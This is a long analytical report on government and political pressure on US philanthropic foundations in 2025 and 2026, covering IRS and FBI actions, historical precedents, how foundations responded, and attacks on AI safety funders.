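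In *Protecting America's Tax-Exempt Sector from Foreign Influence*, Smith argues that a hostile government is using the tax code "to sow chaos and division". Voters have an interest in knowing whether a foreign state pays for political campaigns in their country, and shell companies can hide those payments. But American charities may lawfully accept foreign gifts. The committee says it is examining whether existing law is adequate, which implies that some of the conduct it dislikes may be legal now. That is a better argument for new disclosure rules than for revoking exemptions under existing law.

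Critics have raised legal objections to how officials choose their targets. Walter Olson of the libertarian Cato Institute wrote that "the IRS is not supposed to apply an ideological line in revoking tax exemption". The "no doubt" standard in *Bob Jones* supports his objection. Tom Brzozowski, a former Justice Department counsel on domestic terrorism, told CBS News that agents may read public information freely but need a factual basis, called predication, before they store it in a government database. He questioned what basis the FBI had for its list.

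Section 6103 of the tax code, which protects taxpayer privacy, generally lets the IRS share returns with the Justice Department for tax cases, but for other crimes prosecutors usually need a judge's order. Doggett and Sewell asked whether IRS employees working under the FBI had disclosed returns without such an order. Doing so could be a serious violation if the investigation is really about protest and not about tax.

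Section 7217 may protect foundations less than its supporters hope, because NSPM-7 doesn't name any foundation and the statute exempts the attorney general. The Treasury's reported plan is more open to challenge under the statute, because the Post named particular taxpayers. Proving a violation would require evidence that someone asked the IRS to investigate one of them, and lawsuits seeking records and letters from Congress have not yet produced that evidence.

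### What the November 2026 election changes

After the November 3 elections, Democrats were preparing to run investigations. On November 18 the House Oversight Democrats (2026) told one of the president's sons to preserve his records and wrote that voters had given their party "a sweeping mandate" for oversight in the new Congress, which meets in January 2027. That is the party's own description of the result, not a seat count, but the party clearly expected a majority in the House.

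The majority party holds the committee chairs, who can call hearings and issue subpoenas. The House Ways and Means Committee (2026) defended its demands to the Singham groups by citing House Rule X, which gives it authority over tax law, and *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), in which the Supreme Court called the power of inquiry essential to legislating. Any majority could make the same arguments. Smith's subpoenas expire with the old House unless the new one renews them, and a Democratic chair could subpoena the IRS for answers to Doggett's sixteen questions.

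Section 6103 also lets the chair of Ways and Means obtain tax returns and related IRS files from the Treasury. A Democratic chair could therefore ask whether the IRS has opened audits of the Open Society Foundations or the other groups that the Post named, although the committee would have to keep the answer confidential. The chair of the Senate Finance Committee has the same power, but a Democrat would hold that position only if the Senate majority changed.

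A House majority cannot withdraw NSPM-7 or the Bondi memo, close a grand jury investigation or stop an audit. The president, the attorney general and the IRS keep those powers until January 2029. Congress could limit them by law, but Trump could veto the bill. The House could also try to restrict the IRS's budget, but it would need the Senate's agreement. Enforcing a subpoena against an official usually depends on slow lawsuits or on prosecutors who work for the president. Gibson (2026) reported in *Revealed*, an article for the partisan newsletter Raw America, that the administration now wants agencies to get Trump's approval before any employee testifies to Congress. If agencies comply, the new committee chairs may have to fight for each witness.

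The election probably removes one source of pressure on funders but leaves the more dangerous one in place. It may also expose conservative funders to the same kind of subpoena.

### How the period differs from 1952 and 1969

| | 1952 to 1954 | 1969 | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who led | Special House committees | The tax committees of both chambers | The president, Justice Department and Treasury, with House committees alongside |
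| Main means | Questionnaires and hearings | A new tax law | Memoranda, criminal investigations and subpoenas |
| Who felt it most | A few large foundations | Every private foundation | Selected liberal and left-wing groups |
| Chance to answer | In public in 1952, mostly in writing in 1954 | Public hearings before the vote | Often none before a subpoena, audit or indictment |
| Result by the end | Critical reports but no major law | Permanent taxes and limits | At least four criminal investigations and one major indictment |

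In 1969 foundations could read the bill, testify and find senators who would soften it, and the rules they then had to follow applied equally to their critics' foundations. NSPM-7 needed no hearing or vote, and an organization may learn that officials have discussed it only from a newspaper. But a later president can cancel the memorandum in a day, while most of the 1969 rules have lasted more than half a century.

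The Reece Committee's reasoning is a closer parallel. The committee stretched "subversion" to cover scholarship it disliked, and the lists of suspect views in NSPM-7 and the Bondi memo make it easier to stretch "terrorism" in a similar way. But officials who apply these lists can open criminal cases, whereas the committee could only publish a report.

The nearest precedent for the method is the Special Service Staff, an IRS unit that also took names from the FBI. The IRS disbanded it after the public learned of it. In 2026 the IRS continued its work with the FBI after confirming the partnership on the record.

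## How foundations responded in 2025 and 2026

Most American foundations changed some part of how they worked after January 2025. Some dropped grantees that the administration disliked, while others raised their spending and helped grantees pay for lawyers. The broadest evidence comes from surveys of foundation leaders in 2025 and 2026 by the Center for Effective Philanthropy, a nonprofit that studies foundations.

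### What foundation leaders told researchers

The center ran its latest surveys in May 2026, and the leaders of 183 foundations and 329 nonprofits answered, according to The NonProfit Times' *Philanthropy Can Not Fill Gaps Left By Federal Attacks On NPOs* (2026). All the foundations were independent or community foundations that give at least $5 million a year. In 2025, 227 of 763 eligible foundations responded, or 30 percent. If the center approached about as many in 2026, the response rate fell to roughly 24 percent. Nonresponse could bias the results either way, because foundations trying to avoid attention may ignore a questionnaire about politics, but so may those that have changed nothing and have little to report.

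In 2026, 93 percent of the chief executives who answered reported at least one change in their approach to the foundation's work, according to the Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Evolving Foundation Responses to a Sector in Crisis* (2026). Any change counted, whether bold or timid. In a poll reported by the Chronicle of Philanthropy, only 22 percent of foundation leaders said they had made significant changes to their grantmaking strategy in the previous year.

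Two other results from May 2026 seem to conflict. Fifty-three percent of chief executives cited "some form of risk aversion" as a barrier to their foundation's response, while 48 percent said their foundation had increased its engagement in policy or advocacy.

These may be largely different foundations. The two figures add up to 101 percent, so at least 1 percent of the executives gave both answers, though as many as 48 percent could have. A foundation can fit both descriptions if it did more advocacy than before but less than its chief executive wanted. Smith Arrillaga and Buteau argue in *Who Holds the Keys?* that foundation boards hold much of the power to respond, and a cautious board can restrain a willing executive.

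The phrase "policy or advocacy" also covers a good deal of politically safe work. A foundation that lobbied against the House's proposed tax increase in 2025, as the 1969 law allows, could truthfully report more policy work even if it had turned away an immigrant rights group.

Also, not all risk aversion comes from fear of the government. In the center's 2025 interviews, one foundation leader complained that the board leaned too far toward "protecting our own resources", meaning the endowment. A board that refuses to spend more because it fears a fall in share prices is averse to risk, but not because of government pressure. The 53 percent figure is therefore probably too high as a measure of political fear among the executives who answered.

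Foundation leaders appeared much less worried in the 2025 survey. *A Sector in Crisis* (Buteau, Smith Arrillaga and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 9 percent saw a significant risk to their foundation's ability to operate freely, and 11 percent had met backlash or opposition to its mission. Asked which risks concerned them most, 46 percent chose legal risks, 35 percent chose risks to their reputation, and 14 percent chose the risk that government action could force the foundation to close. But the survey closed on September 24, 2025, the day before Trump signed NSPM-7. Foundations may well have grown more worried after that, but the 9 and 53 percent figures can't be compared to measure the change because the two surveys asked different questions.

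The typical respondent also had little reason to expect a subpoena. The median foundation in 2025 had eight employees and gave away $12 million a year, and the most common fields were education, human services and health. Foundations that funded social justice were more exposed. They were slightly more likely than others to have made emergency grants, increased unrestricted grants and changed their program goals, though a change in goals could mean either a retreat or a stronger commitment.

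About two-thirds of foundation leaders in 2025 rated their own foundation as at least moderately effective in its willingness to take risks, but only about three in ten nonprofit leaders said the same of their funders. One nonprofit leader suspected that foundation boards had told their staff to "just hunker down and don't do anything risky".

### Journalism and the Scalawag grants

Some of the best-documented withdrawals affected small news organizations that practice "movement journalism", which openly serves social movements. CJR's *Walking Targets* (2026), by an organizer who has written for two of these outlets, describes several losses.

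Prism, a news site founded in 2019, lost about half a million dollars in foundation support in 2026. Two foundations chose not to renew multiyear grants. Prism got more than 90 percent of its money from grants, so it laid off two people and cut its freelance budget in half. Its editor in chief, Lara Witt, believes many foundations now avoid groups that the government may target and are saving their money to defend themselves. She may be right, but foundations often decline to renew grants, and neither foundation has made its reasons public.

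The case of Scalawag, a magazine that covers the American South, is better documented. In April 2026 its executive director, Da'Shaun Harrison, revealed that a foundation had rescinded a three-year grant, which cost the magazine $210,000. The foundation objected to an October 7, 2025, newsletter that commemorated Palestinians killed over the previous two years and linked to the media office of Gaza's Hamas-run government. It wrote in an email that Scalawag appeared "not only to condone but actually celebrate" violence. Soon afterward, Harrison said, another funder withheld $425,000 of a promised $575,000, explaining only that Scalawag had failed a "compliance review".

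The rescinded grant does not meet the test for a chilling effect. The sum and rough timing are clear, and the foundation gave its reason in a private email, which is better evidence than a press release. The reason was moral disagreement, which would be enough to end a grant under any president. Press On, a Southern media collective, says that outlets lost support for covering Palestine long before Trump took office, which also suggests a cause other than his administration. Nothing in the record shows that the foundation feared being accused of supporting terrorism, though it may have kept such a fear to itself.

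The second grant is harder to classify, because a "compliance review" could mean two things. Scalawag may have broken a term of its agreement, which would make this an ordinary contract dispute. Or a lawyer may have advised the funder to avoid anything connected with Hamas while federal agents were looking for people who finance terrorism. That would be a chilling effect if the grant was lawful, as grants for journalism normally are. The review itself would probably show which explanation is right.

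Other funders behaved differently under the same administration. Borealis Philanthropy's Racial Equity in Journalism Fund, which gives publishers more than $4 million a year, continued to support Prism and Scalawag. Like the Fund for the Republic in the 1950s, a funder created for this kind of journalism has no safer field to move into.

### Trans-led groups

Groups led by transgender people had little foundation money to lose. In *When Philanthropy Bails on the Trans-led Movement, Where Does that Leave Us?* (Chestnut, 2026), an activist with nearly two decades in the movement cites a tracking report that put transgender and gender-nonconforming communities' share of foundation giving at 3 cents of every $100 in 2024, down from 3.5 cents in 2023. With total foundation giving of about $110 billion, the 2024 share comes to about $33 million.

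Chestnut writes that by 2026 there had been a "near complete exodus" of philanthropy from the movement. The 2024 figures show that the share was already shrinking before federal pressure began, but they cannot support Chestnut's claim because they cover a year when Joe Biden was still president. Foundations will not file most of their 2026 tax returns until 2027, so nobody can yet check the size of the later decline. Chestnut is well placed to know which funders have stopped responding, but also has a strong interest in shaming them into coming back.

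### Racial equity programs

Foundations had committed billions of dollars to racial equity after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that many grantmakers later "fell in line with the administration's position". Candid, which compiles data on nonprofits, and ABFE, originally an association for Black foundation executives, warned in a joint report cited by the Chronicle that the effort was "at risk of crumbling".

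Buteau and colleagues interviewed 27 nonprofit leaders, and about half brought up the need to change language about diversity, equity and inclusion on their websites or in grant proposals. One said that funders' programs for Black-led organizations were gone. Another said a funder had marked up a proposal "like a fifth grade paper".

A foundation that closes a race-restricted program, or opens it to applicants of any race, may be following legal advice, as the Gates Foundation may have done with its scholarship. But a funder may lawfully support work against racial inequality and describe it in those words. A funder that asks a grantee to remove them is more likely to be acting out of fear or a wish to please officials than complying with the law. Some of the decline would have happened anyway, because three-year and five-year commitments made in 2020 were due to end by 2025.

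### The Gates Foundation and Arabella Advisors

The largest documented break was between the Gates Foundation and Arabella Advisors, a for-profit consultancy in Washington that administered several big liberal grantmaking funds, including the Sixteen Thirty Fund and the New Venture Fund. On June 24, 2025, the foundation announced internally that it would stop making grants to funds that Arabella managed, according to TheWrap's *Bill Gates Cuts Support of Nonprofit Network Benefiting Democrats*. Arabella had administered $450 million of the foundation's money over 16 years, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Arabella Advisors Dissolves After Years of GOP-Led Investigations* (2025).

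The foundation gave a managerial reason for the break. Its announcement, as quoted by WJBC, an Illinois radio station, said that teams were "increasingly working directly with programmatic partners" instead of through intermediaries. It also called the break "a business decision" in a public statement, according to Pearce's *Bill Gates Cuts Off Dem Dark Money Network* in the conservative Daily Wire. The New York Times, which broke the story, described the decision as one of Bill Gates's efforts to shield the foundation from political pressure.

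Arabella was under pressure. House members had held several hearings about the firm and introduced bills on political money. The District of Columbia's attorney general had investigated whether Arabella broke nonprofit tax law and concluded in 2024 that the accusations were unfounded. By June 2025 Congress was preparing to investigate foundations more widely.

The foundation also lost little by leaving. The $450 million averages about $28 million a year, or 0.3 percent of the record $9 billion it budgeted for 2026 (Fortune, 2026). If it could support the same projects without Arabella, it had little reason to keep the firm, and even a small risk of investigation would have been enough reason to leave.

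The foundation's January 2026 announcement that it would cut up to 500 positions over five years weakens the managerial explanation, because managing many grants directly usually takes more staff than going through an intermediary. The foundation could still manage its grants directly with a smaller staff if it also made fewer, larger grants.

Politics probably affected the timing, since the foundation had used Arabella for 16 years and left as pressure from hostile investigators grew. That pressure would then have chilled the foundation's relationship with the firm, but it would have chilled grantmaking only if some project lost money it would otherwise have received. To find out, a researcher would need to list the projects that Gates paid for through Arabella's funds in 2024 and check which ones it paid for directly in 2026. If nearly all of them kept their money, the foundation changed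 its intermediary while still supporting the same causes.

The decision did make other groups more cautious. Some nonprofits distanced themselves from Arabella to protect their own relationships with Gates, according to a New York Times report that the Chronicle cites. They feared losing a funder and may not have considered the IRS.

Arabella, a consulting firm, announced in November 2025 that it was closing. About 243 of its employees moved to a new company, Sunflower Services, backed by the New Venture Fund and two other nonprofits. The fund's president, Lee Bodner, denied that Gates's departure had prompted the change. The three nonprofits had moved close to $1.2 billion to nearly 200 projects the year before, and they said their work would continue. Years of investigation contributed to Arabella's closure but seem to have done much less damage to the funds it served.

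### Foundations that gave more or spoke out

Foundations also signed joint pledges to defend their freedom to give and speak. Buteau and colleagues mention one organized by the Council on Foundations. Each signer gives up little by joining, and a long list of names makes it harder for officials to single anyone out. Signing is weak evidence that a foundation is willing to make risky grants, because it can sign and still drop its riskiest grantee.

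In the 2025 survey, 99 foundations described new kinds of nonfinancial help they were giving grantees. About 40 of them (41 percent), or nearly a fifth of all survey respondents, were helping with legal support. A quarter of the 99 were helping with advocacy.

Some funders also increased their payout. In March 2025, Buchanan, Heidemann and Bolduc (2025) of the Center for Effective Philanthropy named the Northwest Area Foundation and the Freedom Together Foundation as examples. Richard Besser, president of the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that his foundation's grants had reached "historic highs." Its payout had risen to nearly 7 percent of assets, from about 6 percent in earlier years.

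The Scherman Foundation (2026) promised $10 million over two years for organizations in crisis and for groups defending civil society and "diverse communities under attack". In June 2026, it gave $1.24 million to 19 organizations under that pledge, an average of about $65,000 each. After the federal government canceled a $1.6 million grant to North Carolina Humanities, the Mellon Foundation gave the group $200,000, an eighth of the loss, according to WFAE's *Private foundation to help NC Humanities after federal funding cut* (2025). The group's director called the money a bridge.

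The MacArthur Foundation shows how caution and resistance can coexist in one institution. Its president, Palfrey (2026), wrote in *Philanthropies* in October that it aimed to give more to its grantees and ask less of them. In May its general counsel, Mintz (2026), writing in a personal capacity, had warned that the IRS might use the *Bob Jones* doctrine or the rule against illegal activity to revoke the exemptions of groups the administration disfavors. He also discussed how foundations could manage such risks and still pursue their missions. A foundation that has thought through a possible attack may be more willing to keep making contested grants, as Ford, which had its own lawyers and accountants, was in the 1970s.

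### Hoarding, folding and fighting

*Gilded Giving 2026*, from the left-wing research group the Institute for Policy Studies, sorts these responses into accumulation, capitulation and solidarity (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026). Accumulation means letting a foundation or donor-advised fund grow while paying out a small share of it. Capitulation includes keeping silent, complying in advance, distorting the mission or actively helping a government that punishes its opponents. Solidarity means raising payout, funding social movements and speaking out in public.

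The report is openly political. It describes the United States as an oligarchy and advocates laws to restrain rich donors. The institute receives grants from the Wallace Global Fund, whose staff appear in the report's acknowledgments. The report's categories also reflect its values. Under its definition of capitulation, a foundation that says nothing in public but keeps paying for immigration lawyers has partly capitulated. By the test for a chilling effect, that foundation has not been chilled, but one that signs a defiant statement and stops paying for the lawyers has been.

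Among the 144 private foundations with endowments above $1 billion, the median payout in 2024 was 5.1 percent, barely above the legal minimum of 5 percent. Foundation investments earned an estimated 12 percent that year. A foundation with $1 billion that matched both figures would have earned $120 million, paid out $51 million and ended the year with $69 million more than it started with.

These figures are evidence of a long-standing habit of saving rather than fear, because 2024 came before the new administration. The Lilly Endowment, now the country's largest foundation, paid out only 3 percent in 2024 and reached 5 percent in 2025 for the first time since 2009. Its assets had more than doubled since 2022 as weight-loss drugs raised the value of its holdings. Its giving lagged behind this growth because a foundation has an extra year to meet the minimum, not because of Congress.

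Even the 5 percent minimum can overstate what working charities receive. A foundation may count a transfer to a donor-advised fund toward the minimum, though the fund has no deadline for paying the money out. The Institute for Policy Studies wants to end this practice but expects lobbying by the charitable sector to block the change.

Payout changed only modestly after 2024. In the 2025 survey, almost a third of foundations said they had raised it above what they had planned. In May 2026, a third of independent foundations reported a higher payout than in previous years, and 65 percent called theirs "typical". *We're researchers tracking the nonprofit crisis. Philanthropy's response is not enough* (Smith Arrillaga and Buchanan, 2026) compares the response with that of 2020. Foundation giving rose 15.6 percent after inflation in the first year of the pandemic, but only 3 percent in 2025, when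 it reached $117 billion.

The 3 percent increase came to about $3.4 billion. Federal grants to nonprofits fell by about $14 billion in the first eight months of the new administration, so foundations replaced at most a small part of the loss. Total giving still rose, which rules out a general shutdown. As in the 1970s, a growing total could hide a shift to safer causes such as food banks. But the need for food banks had also grown, so that shift would not by itself prove that foundations were afraid.

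### Grants that nobody proposed

A survey of foundation executives can reveal only what they know and are willing to admit. Suppose 100 groups would have asked a foundation to fund contested work. Twenty never apply because they have heard that the foundation is nervous, and a program officer quietly discourages another 30. If the board approves 45 of the remaining 50, the chief executive could honestly report that the foundation accepted 90 percent of the proposals it received.

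By the autumn of 2025, 40 percent of nonprofits surveyed reported changing how they described their work in public, 20 percent had changed the language they used internally, and 15 percent had moved their programs away from certain areas. One leader of an organization for girls and women said it sometimes wrote "youth" or "community" instead, which was hard because the original words were in its name.

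Changes in wording can also make a retreat look larger than it is, because researchers often sort grants by the words in their descriptions. If a program for Black mothers becomes a program for "families" and serves the same women, a count of racial equity grants will fall even though nobody has lost money. Only the 15 percent who moved their programs had clearly changed the work itself, and some may have done so because they had lost federal funding.

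Grantees also keep things from their funders. In the May 2026 survey, 191 of 328 nonprofit leaders (58 percent) gave reasons for not being completely honest with foundations about their problems. The most common reasons were fear of reduced funding and a lack of chances to speak openly. A group that is afraid to admit it has lost a federal grant is unlikely to propose suing the federal government, so the foundation may believe that no one wants to bring such a suit.

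Fewer written records are also being kept that might one day show which grants fear prevented. In the 2025 survey, 14 percent of nonprofits said they had moved some of their communications from writing to speech. Historians know that Rockefeller's officers had doubts about Kinsey years before the Reece hearings because the officers wrote them down, but a program officer who discouraged an applicant by phone in 2026 will have left no such record.

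## Political hostility toward AI safety funders

AI safety funders are fewer and newer than the foundations that fund civil rights or immigration work. Critics have complained since 2023 that they have too much influence over AI policy. In September 2026, the president and senior Pentagon officials attacked the AI safety movement and its ideas.

### Who pays for AI safety work

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking company in San Francisco that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient's staff investigate possible grants in fields from malaria to AI and recommend the best, and Good Ventures usually pays for them. Both organizations have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to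 do the most good.

Coefficient is a limited liability company, so it has no tax exemption for the IRS to revoke. Good Ventures is a private foundation, so the 1969 rules on payout and lobbying apply to it, but a related 501(c)(4) organization can pay for lobbying.

Outside estimates put Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants at roughly $50 million in 2023. In late 2024 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic money in the field. Spending has probably grown a good deal since then. In 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million in a single call for technical research proposals. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a $36 million grant from Coefficient to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that might work against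 their users. That is most of Open Philanthropy's estimated AI safety total for 2023, though the grant may cover several years.

Two other important funders of AI safety are Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the Future of Life Institute, a public charity that has called for a pause in building the most powerful AI systems. In 2021, the programmer Vitalik Buterin gave the institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper.

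Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects wealth from AI companies to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to Stan. His projection covers all causes and assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public, which Anthropic did in November 2026.

### Fellowships and research contracts

The first wave of criticism concerned people the funders had helped place near government. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told Politico that the fellows might steer lawmakers toward speculative dangers and away from present harms such as bias. Horizon has said that its funders have no say in which fellows it picks or where they work.

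Two months later Politico reported on RAND, a large research organization that had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI and had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Around the same time, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House Science Committee, with four colleagues, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that was setting up an AI safety institute. They objected to the agency's plan to fund outside research without a clear public competition, and described much AI safety research as self-referential and short of outside criticism. Politico reported that RAND was expected to receive some of the funding.

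The committee's letter was the more serious of these complaints because it concerned public money. It was also ordinary oversight of an agency, signed by members of both parties, and it contained no challenge to anyone's tax exemption.

In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked the attorney general whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group that Open Philanthropy had funded, should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). The law requires people who do political work in the United States on behalf of a foreign principal to disclose it. The Justice Department announced no action.

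### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

The subpoenas that AI safety groups received in 2025 came from a company, OpenAI. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to change its corporate structure, and OpenAI suspected that he was secretly behind some of the nonprofits that opposed the plan. NBC News found at least seven groups that had received subpoenas, including Encode, which campaigns for AI laws, and the Midas Project, a small watchdog.

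That October, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had served him at home during dinner. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees about SB 53, a state AI safety bill that Encode had sponsored and OpenAI had resisted. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in a court brief and that OpenAI was entitled to ask who funded Encode. Encode and the Midas Project said that Musk did not fund them.

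The lawsuit against Musk was a reasonable basis for a subpoena about his money, but it is much harder to use it to justify asking for a group's conversations with legislators about an unrelated bill. Even Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that it did not look good.

The episode does not meet the definition of a chilling effect, because the groups feared a company and its lawyers, and it did not silence Encode. Calvin said that Encode's lawyers objected and OpenAI let the matter drop. The governor signed SB 53 in September. But a private subpoena can burden a small group much as a congressional one does. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said insurers refused to cover the group afterward.

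Companies and investors have also put money into politics. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a CNBC report that named OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among the backers of Leading the Future, a political action committee. A connected advocacy group announced a $10 million campaign for a uniform national AI policy, which could override the state safety laws that many grantees support. This competition for influence is lawful, and AI safety donors take part in it too.

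### The attacks of September 2026

In October 2025, David Sacks, an investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would favor it. Anthropic makes the Claude models and talks more about catastrophic risk than its rivals do. In September 2026, the administration widened the attack to the movement that had provided much of the funding for AI safety.

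Warnings from inside the AI industry prompted these attacks. The researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and said that AI could cause human extinction, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both spoken of serious danger. On September 14 Trump told Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Its under secretary for research, Emil Michael, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian". Sacks, who had left his White House post but still advised Trump, called organizations linked to effective altruism part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

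The Pentagon also quarreled with Anthropic, which had sought limits on military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruism of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to force the military into submission, as Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. She adds that the movement makes an easy target. In a 2024 survey, about 70 percent of its members leaned left, and they were mostly young, white, male and highly educated. She attributes the timing to officials wanting to discredit public anxiety about AI before it turned into legislation. That is plausible, though officials gave another reason, that slowing down would let China win.

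Some of the hostility comes from the left. In The New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (2026) argued that Silicon Valley's rich adopted effective altruism because it justified hoarding their wealth. A Democratic committee chair who shared that view would have different reasons to investigate the same donors.

### The case about money and Anthropic

The best argument against the funders concerns the concentration of money, and it applies whether or not AI is dangerous. If one donor supplies more than half of a field's money, groups that need grants have a reason not to contradict that donor. A senator might get the same warning from a fellow in her office, a think tank, a newspaper article and a technical evaluator, and mistake it for four independent opinions when one fortune helped fund them all. Norman Dodd made a similar complaint about the Carnegie and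 Rockefeller "interlock" in 1954. He had better evidence for the concentration of money than for the conspiracy he inferred from it, and the same is true of some current critics.

Open Philanthropy's personal ties to OpenAI and Anthropic are close and well documented. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Two OpenAI researchers, one of them Dario Amodei, were advising Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Karnofsky, who married Daniela, joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024.

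They also have financial ties. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Bass (2026), an online commentator, claimed in a widely debated theory that Good Ventures' stake in Anthropic had grown from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and that it now made up most of the foundation's portfolio. He concluded that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, could not judge Anthropic independently because METR's donors would suffer if Anthropic failed. He made the same charge against the Tarbell Center, which funds journalists who cover AI, and called for a congressional investigation. Three days later, Crozier (2026) made a similar accusation in the conservative Washington Examiner, in an article titled *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

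If Bass's figures are right, there is a conflict of interest that grows with Anthropic's share price. Stan makes the point more carefully than Bass, writing that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". The $7.7 billion stake would not breach the 1969 limit on business holdings, because the law always allows a holding of up to 2 percent. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, the Associated Press reported in November, so the stake would be well below that threshold.

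### What the funders and grantees answer

The funders mainly respond to accusations of conflicts of interest by pointing to their disclosures. Open Philanthropy described Karnofsky's ties to the Amodeis on its web page about the OpenAI grant. Moskovitz moved his Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025 so that any gains would go to charity. This answers the suspicion that he funds warnings about AI to get richer, but not Bass's complaint that the charities themselves will be richer if Anthropic does well.

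METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted computing credits and free access to their models. That contradicts Bass's statement that METR is on Anthropic's payroll. The Tarbell Center says its donors have no control over what its journalists write. Rules like these can stop a donor from dictating a conclusion, but they are less effective against donors' tendency to pick grantees who already agree with them.

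Bass also overstates how much the field depends on one company. Open Philanthropy was paying for AI safety research years before Anthropic existed, with money from Facebook shares. The Future of Life Institute got its fortune from cryptocurrency and wants a pause that would stop Anthropic along with everyone else. Neither seems likely to close if Anthropic's shares fell, though many grants would probably shrink.

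One way to test the theory is to look at bills on which Anthropic and the grantees had different interests. In 2024 the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research group that Open Philanthropy had funded, co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have let the state sue developers whose models lacked proper safeguards. Anthropic declined to support the bill as written and asked for amendments that narrowed the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. It said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs only after legislators had made many of those changes. If the grantee had been working for Anthropic, it would presumably have started with the weaker bill. This is only one case, and the two sides ended up fairly close together, but it fits a group of people with shared beliefs and some real disagreements better than it fits Bass's picture of a machine.

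None of this removes the concern about concentrated funding. The obvious remedy is more donors, and Coefficient has been looking for them. But if most of the new donors earned their money at Anthropic, the conflict of interest would remain.

### Whether any official inquiry has begun

As of December 5, 2026, there is no public record that a congressional committee, the IRS or the Justice Department has opened an inquiry into an AI safety funder.

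In a guide updated this October, ICNL (2025) counted at least 85 congressional investigations of nonprofits since January 2025, about twice as many as in the previous two years. Its tracker, last updated on November 2, lists dozens of actions between June and October, but Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures and other AI safety funders do not appear in any of them. In September, members of the Senate Finance Committee repeated the names of the organizations that the New York Post had linked to the Treasury's reported revocation plan, and no AI safety funder was among them.

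An AI safety funder could be under confidential audit, or could be one of the unnamed groups in the leaked IRS memo, without the public knowing. Nothing published so far suggests this, and it would be odd for officials who attack effective altruism on television to leak the names of other targets but not this one.

The tracker also shows how committees start investigating a large donor. On September 14 the House Oversight Committee wrote to Bloomberg Philanthropies about its support for environmental lawsuits, and argued that its grants to a group working in China might make American activists agents of the Chinese Communist Party. In August four Republican members of Congress raised the Hewlett Foundation's role in California's dealings with China. In both cases suspicion of foreign influence gave lawmakers a reason to look at grants they already disliked. Republicans have made the same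 argument about AI, but so far against people other than AI safety funders.

### The letters about data centers

On June 4, 2026, three Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the government what it was doing about foreign campaigns against American AI. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the committee's chairman, signed the letter with John Joyce of Pennsylvania and Bob Latta of Ohio. They sent it to FBI director Kash Patel and to Sacks and Michael Kratsios, who co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, and asked for a briefing by June 18.

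The letter said there was evidence that "strongly suggests foreign influence campaigns targeting artificial intelligence development in the U.S.", according to Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op*. It blamed foreign adversaries, particularly China, and relied on two reports, one from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, and one from Power The Future, which campaigns against environmental groups. Neither the passages Gizmodo quotes nor the fuller description in Scott's (2026) *House Republicans Claim China Is Funding Grassroots Opposition To U.S. Data Centers* mentions an AI safety funder.

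The two reports are about donors to environmental and left-wing causes. The Bitcoin Policy Institute named Hansjörg Wyss and the Oak Foundation, the charity of the British billionaire Alan Parker. The institute said foreign-tied charities had put more than $2 billion into American advocacy, and that much of this money now reached groups fighting data centers. As Scott notes, the reports found funding relationships and similar messages but did not show that any foreign government had directed an American campaign.

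Other Republicans followed with requests of their own.

| Date in 2026 | Who asked | What they wanted | Whom they named |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 4 | Guthrie, Joyce and Latta | An FBI and White House briefing | China and other foreign adversaries |
| June 10 | Senator Tom Cotton | A Justice Department investigation | Neville Roy Singham's network and a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders hosted |
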